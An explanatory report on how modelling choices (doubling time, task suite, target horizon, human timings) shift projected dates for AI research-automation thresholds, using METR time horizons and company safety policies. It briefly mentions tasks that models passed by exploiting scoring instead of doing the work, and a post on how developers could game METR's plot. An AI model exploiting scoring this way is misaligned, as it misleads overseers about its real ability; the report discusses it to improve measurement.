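# How modelling choices change the projected dates of AI research thresholds

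## AI research thresholds, time horizons and how a date is projected

An AI research threshold is a level of ability to automate or speed up AI research at which an AI developer or outside evaluator considers the risks or the developer's duties to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have each written such thresholds into a safety policy. They are concerned about a feedback loop in which AI that does much of the work of AI research brings better AI sooner. The other dangers they watch for, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, would then also arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone could prepare.

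A common way to estimate when AI will reach a given research threshold is to take a measure of ability that has grown steadily for years, assume the growth will continue, and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. Much of this work uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model has a stated chance of completing successfully. The calculation is simple, but choosing its inputs takes judgement, and defensible choices can produce dates that are years apart.

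### What a verdict on one model leaves open

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks and often includes the developer's judgement of whether the model has crossed a threshold. That judgement covers one model at one time. If the model has not crossed the threshold, the judgement alone doesn't show whether it falls far short or whether its successor will cross in three months.

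In November 2026, for example, Anthropic published two different conclusions about its AI research threshold. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced in an amended prospectus for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both can be true because the card is about a single model, while Anthropic based the later determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. Someone who read only the card would not have known how close the company thought the threshold was.

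Waiting for the verdict to change also means recognising faster progress late. By the time test scores show it, Zinner points out, the research that produced those models is already over. Anthropic admitted in its November filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Its formal risk reports come out every three to six months. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.6 in six. A margin that looked comfortable in one report can therefore be gone by the next.

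The preparations also take a long time. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious research projects to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. OpenAI has a lower threshold partly so that its investments in safety and security will be well advanced before it reaches the higher one. To choose a sensible start date for this work, a company needs at least a rough idea of when it will reach the threshold.

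### The thresholds in the companies' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, lists two ways to reach the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

The other route is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

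"Double the rate" here means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, which a company moving at double the rate would achieve in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

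OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI research capability. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At that level OpenAI requires stronger security controls. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, shown by either an early sign or a late one. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

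These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of OpenAI's framework was coming. On 1 September, the company still used the existing framework to classify its new model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar pair of levels. The first was for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. The second was for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

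The companies' thresholds differ considerably. Anthropic's acceleration route requires a factor of two, and OpenAI's Critical level requires a factor of five, measured from a different baseline. Some of the wording is also vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from today's models, which are already superhuman at narrow tasks. The objection is fair, and it matters to forecasters as much as to regulators, because nobody can project the date of an event without knowing what counts as that event.

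### Choosing a target number

These thresholds describe a replaced workforce, an assistant for every researcher, or a pace of progress, rather than a time horizon. To use METR's measurements, a forecaster therefore has to decide what time horizon would amount to reaching one of them, and the company documents contain no guidance on this.

The usual threshold is one month of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, counts a month as 167 working hours, since human workers need nights and weekends off, and gives two reasons for choosing it. The first is Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the same task would necessarily exceed human performance at things like writing large applications and making new scientific discoveries. The second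 is that new employees finish onboarding and start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that can handle month-long tasks might be able to pick up the background that a real job requires.

Both reasons concern general usefulness rather than any company's threshold. A model might well meet OpenAI's High level by the time it succeeds at half of all month-long software tasks, and possibly long before. A model at that point would probably still be unable to replace Anthropic's entire research staff, whose projects can run longer and who can't fail half the time. Kwa and colleagues warn that their forecast covers only software tasks, which is much less than Ngo had in mind. The 167 hours are best treated as a convention for making projections comparable, and anyone who ties them to a particular threshold should justify the link.

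Thresholds about the pace of progress fit even less well, because the forecaster has to project the pace itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice the previous year's, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement goes in five steps. The figures below come from the 2025 paper except where another source is named.

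1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The paper used 170 of them. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. In a longer one, the job is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster, which takes about 8 hours. The longest tasks take 30 hours.
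2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR gathered over 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks METR had no timings and its researchers estimated the length.
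3. The model tries each task several times, about eight in the paper. Each try counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
4. METR relates success to task length by fitting a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results. Models do well on short tasks and worse on long ones.
5. METR picks a success rate and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses it. The length at 50 percent is the 50% horizon, and the length at 80 percent is the 80% horizon.

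A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. People often misread it as the time the model works by itself, but models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts new results.

A model's 50% time horizon is a much better guide to its success rate across a mixed batch of tasks than to its chance on any particular one, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour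 maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against the date on which its developer first announced the model. They put the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line, and fitted a line to the points. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data under their statistical procedure) of 166 to 240 days.

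### The projection formula

If the doubling time stays constant, which is what forecasters mean by an exponential curve, the date follows from four inputs:

date = release date of the starting model + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings. Going from a 1-hour horizon to an 8-hour horizon takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At 200 days per doubling, that takes 600 days.

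If a model has a horizon of 39 minutes and horizons double every 218 days, the one-month target is about 4.8 years away. A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 257 times the starting horizon, which takes almost exactly 8 doublings of 218 days each.

The projected date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon or the target. If the doubling time is twice as long, at 436 days, each of the 8 doublings takes twice as long and the date is 4.8 years later. Halving the starting horizon to 19.5 minutes adds only one doubling, which delays the date by 218 days, or 0.6 years. Doubling the target causes the same delay.

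The doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while the starting and target horizons affect it only through a logarithm. With 8 doublings to go, an error of one eighth in the doubling time, or 27 days out of 218, shifts the projected date as much as a factor-of-two error in the starting horizon. That is a small error for a quantity that people estimate from a dozen or so models.

A measurement can therefore be badly wrong and still give a usable date, provided that it is wrong by the same factor for every model. If METR's tasks overstated every model's horizon tenfold, correcting for that would add 3.3 doublings, which at 207 days each would delay the projected date by a little under two years. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their forecast. They add that errors in the horizons tend to be correlated across models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts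 all the results in the same direction. They therefore trust the slope of their trend more than they trust any single model's horizon. This is reassuring because the date depends mostly on the slope, but it applies only to sampling errors in an existing trend. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether it holds for real work.

The projected date also depends on the starting point. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, with 207 days per doubling, the one-month horizon arrives after 6.5 doublings, in late December 2028. That is about half a year before the paper's central estimate of mid-2029. Much of the gap arises because o3 was better than the long-run trend line would have predicted for its release date. Projecting from the latest record-holder assumes that its lead over the line is permanent, while following the fitted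 line assumes that the lead is luck or a passing advantage. The date varies more across the confidence interval for the doubling time. Starting from o3, 166 days per doubling gives the beginning of April 2028 and 240 days gives late July 2029.

### A projection from January 2026

The example here is a forecaster in January 2026, when METR had just moved to a larger task suite, TH1.1. A projection from that month is recent enough to be relevant, and it can already be compared with what happened next.

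The forecaster starts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. The target is 167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long and requires 4.97 doublings. At METR's estimate of 131 days per doubling, that takes 651 days, so the projected date is 6 September 2027.

The projection is not accurate to the day, and even "early September 2027" overstates its precision. An exact base date is still useful for measuring how far each change of method moves the result. A 20 percent longer doubling time would delay the date by about 130 days, as would halving the starting horizon.

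The starting horizon had just changed. METR's earlier suite had put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With the same doubling time, that lower figure delays the date by only 19 days. The upper end of METR's range for the model was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data. Even starting from 20 hours would bring the date forward by only about eight months, to the end of December 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, but 320 minutes was the figure available to forecasters in January.

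The target, meaning the number of working hours that is supposed to represent the threshold, moves the date further and has the least evidence behind it of any input. The table changes only this number and keeps the same model and 131-day doubling time.

| Target horizon | Working hours | Doublings from 320 minutes | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 40 | 2.91 | December 2026 |
| One month | 167 | 4.97 | September 2027 |
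| Three months | 501 | 6.55 | around 1 April 2028 |
| One year | 2,004 | 8.55 | December 2028 |

The time horizon is projected to take two calendar years to grow from a week to a year. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold is here now or two years off, because one thinks a week-long horizon is enough to transform AI research and the other thinks it takes a year-long one.

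On the projected curve, the best public model should have reached a 16-hour horizon around 20 June 2026 and about 39 hours by early December, both before the target date. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on TH1.1 because the suite has too few long tasks. It posted that warning on 8 May 2026, when it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. TH1.1, which supplied the starting horizon, can therefore be used to check only the first 1.6 of the 4.97 doublings. Checking the rest requires longer tasks or a different measure.

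The formula gives the date a developer releases a model with the target horizon, because METR's trend is based on release dates. But AI research happens inside the companies, where staff can use a model before the public does. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, says that the data Anthropic showed METR in 2026 included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. A threshold defined by AI's effect on a company's own research is therefore reached earlier than the projected date, by however long the company uses the model before releasing it.

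## Choosing the set of tasks

The projected date of 6 September 2027 uses measurements from TH1.1, a task suite that METR had only just adopted. A forecast made a few weeks earlier would have had to use the original suite, TH1, from March 2025. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, and the horizon of the best models since 2023 doubles every 165 days. A horizon of one month of work is then 5.12 doublings away, or about 844 days, which gives a date in mid-March 2028.

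The same model, target and formula therefore give dates just over six months apart. Almost all of the gap comes from the doubling time.

### What METR changed

TH1 combines three collections of tasks, which Kwa and colleagues chose to cover skills needed for research or software engineering. The largest, HCAST, supplies 97 tasks that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, most of which take a person less than half a minute. The trend couldn't go back to GPT-2 without such short tasks, because GPT-2 fails at nearly everything longer.

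For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the original paper. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

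| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human timings | 6 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, with 95 percent confidence interval | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2023, with 95 percent confidence interval | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Projected date for a one-month horizon | March 2028 | September 2027 |

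### Why the trend became steeper

An error that is the same for every model does not change the doubling time, but the switch to TH1.1 lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4, both from 2023, fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. On a logarithmic chart, this lowers the left end of the line and raises the right end, making the line steeper.

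Comparing two models shows the size of the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 877 days after the first version of GPT-4, and neither model changed between the TH1 and TH1.1 measurements. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days. METR's fitted lines use more models, but they steepen for the same reason.

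METR had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so it thinks their distribution of difficulty probably differs slightly from that of the old ones. It considers TH1.1 the better suite overall, and TH1.1 is clearly better for forecasting because it has twice as many long tasks and fewer broken ones. But without a fixed rule for adding tasks, the next expansion could change the slope again, in either direction.

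TH1.1's estimate of 131 days is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 keeps 102 of TH1's tasks unchanged and another 53 in revised form. Replacing part of a suite should normally move the estimate less than replacing all of it, so a shift almost to the edge of the interval is larger than expected. Some of the shift may also come from the choice of models, since METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.

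The new estimate of 131 days per doubling comes from a fit that starts in 2023, while METR's old estimate of seven months covers the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, contrasts faster estimated progress with the old estimate and treats it as the most relevant news. METR's estimate for the period since 2019 hardly changed. It is 196 days on either suite, partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their TH1 results. About half of the 65-day difference between 196 and 131 comes from starting the fit in 2023, and about half comes from the switch of suite.

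### The new test software

METR also switched its test software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This could affect the results because the models' prompts and tools changed along with it.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes on Vivaria to 270 on Inspect. The new tasks then raised it by 19 percent, to 320 minutes, but the net gain was 11 percent because the software change had lowered it. In the running example, the software change moves the date 13 days later and the new tasks move it 32 days earlier. These figures cover only the effect through the starting horizon.

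The effect on the slope is less clear. On the old tasks, the change of software lowered the horizon of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by about a third and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, by about the same proportion. Differences like these would steepen the line, as the new tasks did. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the results were nearly identical. For example, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

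METR concludes that the software explains a fairly small share of the changes, and the second comparison supports this conclusion. The newest of those three models was o3, from April 2025, so Inspect may still suit the most recent models a little better.

### The ceiling of a suite

METR needs both successes and failures to fit a curve to a model's results. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50 percent, and very different curves fit them about equally well. The uncertainty is therefore largest above the central estimate. On TH1, Opus 4.5's upper bound was 4.4 times its central estimate. The long tasks added in TH1.1 reduced that to 2.3 times.

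If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, starting the projection from the top of Opus 4.5's interval rather than the bottom makes the projected date of a one-month horizon about 15 months earlier on TH1 and 9 months earlier on TH1.1.

The improvement didn't last long. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 16 months in the projection. David Rein of METR warned at the time that the result was very noisy.

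Statistical details also matter more near the ceiling. METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions explains that a mistake it corrected in March had inflated the newest models' horizons the most. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would delay the projected date by 42 days, before counting any effect on the slope.

When few tasks are near the limit of a model's ability, a handful of results can also decide its score. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about TH1, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time. Getting one or two more right would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The post argues that a developer could achieve this by training on many problems in machine learning and cybersecurity, the subjects of many of METR's tasks.

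METR keeps some of its tasks private and checks suspicious successes by hand, but developers can still train their models on similar problems. The bigger concern for forecasters is that all the leading companies might do more of this each year, because the slope of the fitted line would then overstate the general improvement. If one company did it once, its model would be an outlier with a limited effect on the line.

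METR has responded mainly by making longer tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. By May, the best models had also reached the 16-hour limit of TH1.1, so the suite could not test most of the running example's projection.

Some forecasters get past the ceiling by using a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's index to infer that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The running example gives a similar figure, about 39 hours for early December 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because to convert an index score into a horizon, Todd has to assume that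 the relationship seen among models METR could measure still holds for models it couldn't.

### TH2

METR published results for public models on a new task suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The new suite includes more open-ended work and some tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

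Another change of slope as large as the last one would move the projected date by several months. The switch to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time by 21 percent. If a new suite shortened it by a further 21 percent, to about 104 days, the January projection would move from 6 September 2027 to late April 2027. If the new suite instead lengthened the doubling time back to 165 days, the date would be late February 2028.

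Any difference between the doubling times on TH1.1 and TH2 shouldn't be attributed to the tasks alone, because by November METR could also draw on ten more months of model releases. The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 is a better test of the tasks' effect, because METR measured many of the same models on both suites. A similar test for TH2 would have to rely on older models, since the newest ones are above the range that TH1.1 measures reliably.

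For a new projection, TH2 is still the natural choice. A suite with longer tasks needs less extrapolation to reach a one-month target, and a model's failures on those tasks give METR the data it needs to fit the curve. A forecaster who adopts TH2 should take both the starting horizon and the doubling time from it, because combining a horizon from one suite with a doubling time from another mixes two measuring scales.

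A serious drawback of longer tasks is that they are expensive to time, because several experts must be paid to work on the same problem for weeks rather than an afternoon. TH1.1 already relied on estimated times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

### How long the tasks take people

Any error in the human times carries over to the horizons. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example. The contributor had written easy and hard versions of a task, and METR's data listed the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

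Even real timings can mislead, because METR normally averages only the successful attempts. The contributor imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them 1 to 100. If both have recorded times, those times would be about the same, because people who would have needed 80 hours for the second task presumably gave up or ran out of time and were left out of the average.

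*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such problems matter. METR's analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known. The reanalysis allows for uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no person completed, and carries it through to the horizons and the doubling time.

The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For the running example, a 10 percent change is 65 days in either direction. The horizons moved much more:

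- Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a failure suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. Applied to Opus 4.5, that brings the projected date forward by between 47 and 73 days.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. That is 1.2 doublings, or 157 days.
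- Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14 percent wider.

Another critical post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treats the human times as known because its author lacked the raw data on them. The author feared that this made the intervals far too narrow. The last result of the reanalysis suggests that they are only moderately too narrow.

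The results also support Kwa and colleagues' view that the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21 percent, more than twice the largest change ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times.

One possible bias remains untested. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easy ones. Suppose an ordinary baseliner (one of the people METR times) would need twice the recorded time for tasks of several hours, while the times for tasks of a few minutes are correct. Opus 4.5's horizon would then be 640 minutes instead of 320, and GPT-4's would stay at 3.5. The horizon would have doubled 7.5 times over the same period instead of 6.5, which cuts the doubling time by about 13 percent. With both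 corrections, the projected date moves to February 2027.

There is no evidence that the bias exists, let alone that it is this large. METR does say that its contractors on software tasks have more experience than those on machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, so their skill varies with the kind of task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether skill also varies with difficulty.

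The choice of people has also drawn broader criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the baseliners an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR discloses that the baseliners are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and doesn't present them as typical workers. It considers a task to be two hours long if a new employee or freelancer with the right skills, but no knowledge of the project, could finish it in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

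Witkin's objection is strong against reading a horizon as the length of an ordinary employee's task. It matters less for the projected trend, because the doubling time stays the same if baseliners are faster than typical workers by the same factor at every task.

### Does twice the time mean twice as hard?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

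The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere, difficulty rises at close to the steady rate that METR assumes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This is a reason to suspect that 131 days is too short. The fit behind that number starts in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and by April 2025 o3's was about two hours. The leading models crossed the whole easy stretch in those two years. The running example begins at 320 minutes, well past that stretch, so the remaining doublings should all be harder. If models kept gaining ability at the same underlying rate, their horizons would now grow more slowly than the fitted line predicts.

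It is hard to say how much more slowly, because Nguyen and Fithian's curve describes the tasks in the suite, and few of those are long enough to show how difficulty changes beyond eight hours. They recommend reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. This advice applies well to TH2.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

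METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in domains outside software, but with horizons at different levels. For visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

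A horizon 40 times shorter adds 5.3 doublings to the projection, and one 100 times shorter adds 6.6. At 131 days per doubling, the one-month horizon would then arrive between August 2029 and January 2030, rather than in September 2027. This shift is much larger than the one between TH1 and TH1.1, even with the doubling time unchanged.

For an AI research threshold, a suite of software tasks is still the best starting point. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and fixing what goes wrong, and a model can do most of that without using a graphical interface. The case for using only software tasks is strongest for a threshold like OpenAI's High level, where the model assists a researcher who can supply whatever it lacks.

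The case for relying on automatically scored tasks is much weaker for thresholds that require AI to replace the researchers. Anthropic's models can't fully substitute for its research staff until they are good enough at every essential part of the job, so the date depends on the last essential skill they acquire. A suite of automatically scored tasks may well leave that skill out. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction. Naam likewise argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones.

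METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and its staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful. A forecaster who wants to date full replacement should therefore look for a separate trend in judgement-heavy work and use whichever date is later.

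## Comparing benchmark tasks with real research work

An AI research threshold concerns work inside a laboratory, where tasks arise from ongoing projects and no evaluator has cleaned them up first. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out multi-step jobs with tools such as a code editor) completed just under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By then, the best public model should have had a 50% horizon of about 30 hours, based on the trend in the running example. How much this gap delays a threshold depends on its cause and whether it is growing.

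### What machine-scored tasks leave out

METR gives people and models the same self-contained tasks, with clear criteria for success. Most research work is messier.

Much of real research work depends on prior context. Someone who has been on a project for a year knows which dataset is broken and why the team dropped an idea last spring. METR's comparison is fair because its human baseliners lack this knowledge too, but a model at work competes with colleagues who have it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used email as an example in 2025. Models could already write a reasonable email, but they often didn't know the sender's schedule, what the sender wanted, or what the sender and recipient had discussed before.

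Goals at work are also vague. Lee points out that what needs doing may be unclear, that the aim can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Automatic scoring requires a fixed criterion, so automatically scored tasks can't include any of this. METR found that models do worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. If success means a change the maintainers would accept, a model that passes 80 percent of the tests succeeds about 40 percent of the time.

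Benchmark tasks and real research also differ in feedback. An agent on a coding task can usually run the program, see what breaks and try again, using little time or compute. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for a week can't be repeated so freely. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes the tasks' loose limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same divide inside AI companies, where agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but are significantly weaker when the work needs strategic judgement.

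METR tested judgement directly in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and none of the evaluations they designed were useful to METR's staff. Newsroom America reports that models were "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year ago, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Judgement is improving, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

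Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on tasks that its own staff do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard for an employee.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on research tasks that arose at work. The first set appeared on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026) and covered January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

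OpenAI reasonably left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. But uncertain outcomes are probably most common in vague, judgement-heavy work, so the success rates may be least informative about the work that is hardest to automate. High-level planning also made up only a minimal share of the agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

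OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post on 18 November with the same main title, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, a caveat from OpenAI noted in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started handing over harder jobs, which would hide some of it. There is some evidence for the second possibility. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users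 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted a task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. Those users are outside customers, though, and grouping tasks by length already removes part of the effect of a change in delegated tasks.

The averages also combine widely varying success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those involving launching them, and 25 percent of those involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The low figures matter most for a threshold that requires AI to replace the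 staff.

OpenAI's High level, by contrast, is a threshold about assistance, equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, and the result doesn't establish that OpenAI's models have reached the High level. But it suggests that a one-month horizon is much too high a target for that level.

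Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it shows success rates but no trend over time.

### Turning the success rates into horizons

A forecaster can roughly apply METR's method to OpenAI's figures by placing the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their limits, and drawing a logistic curve through each month's two success rates.

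| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at work | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon at work | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

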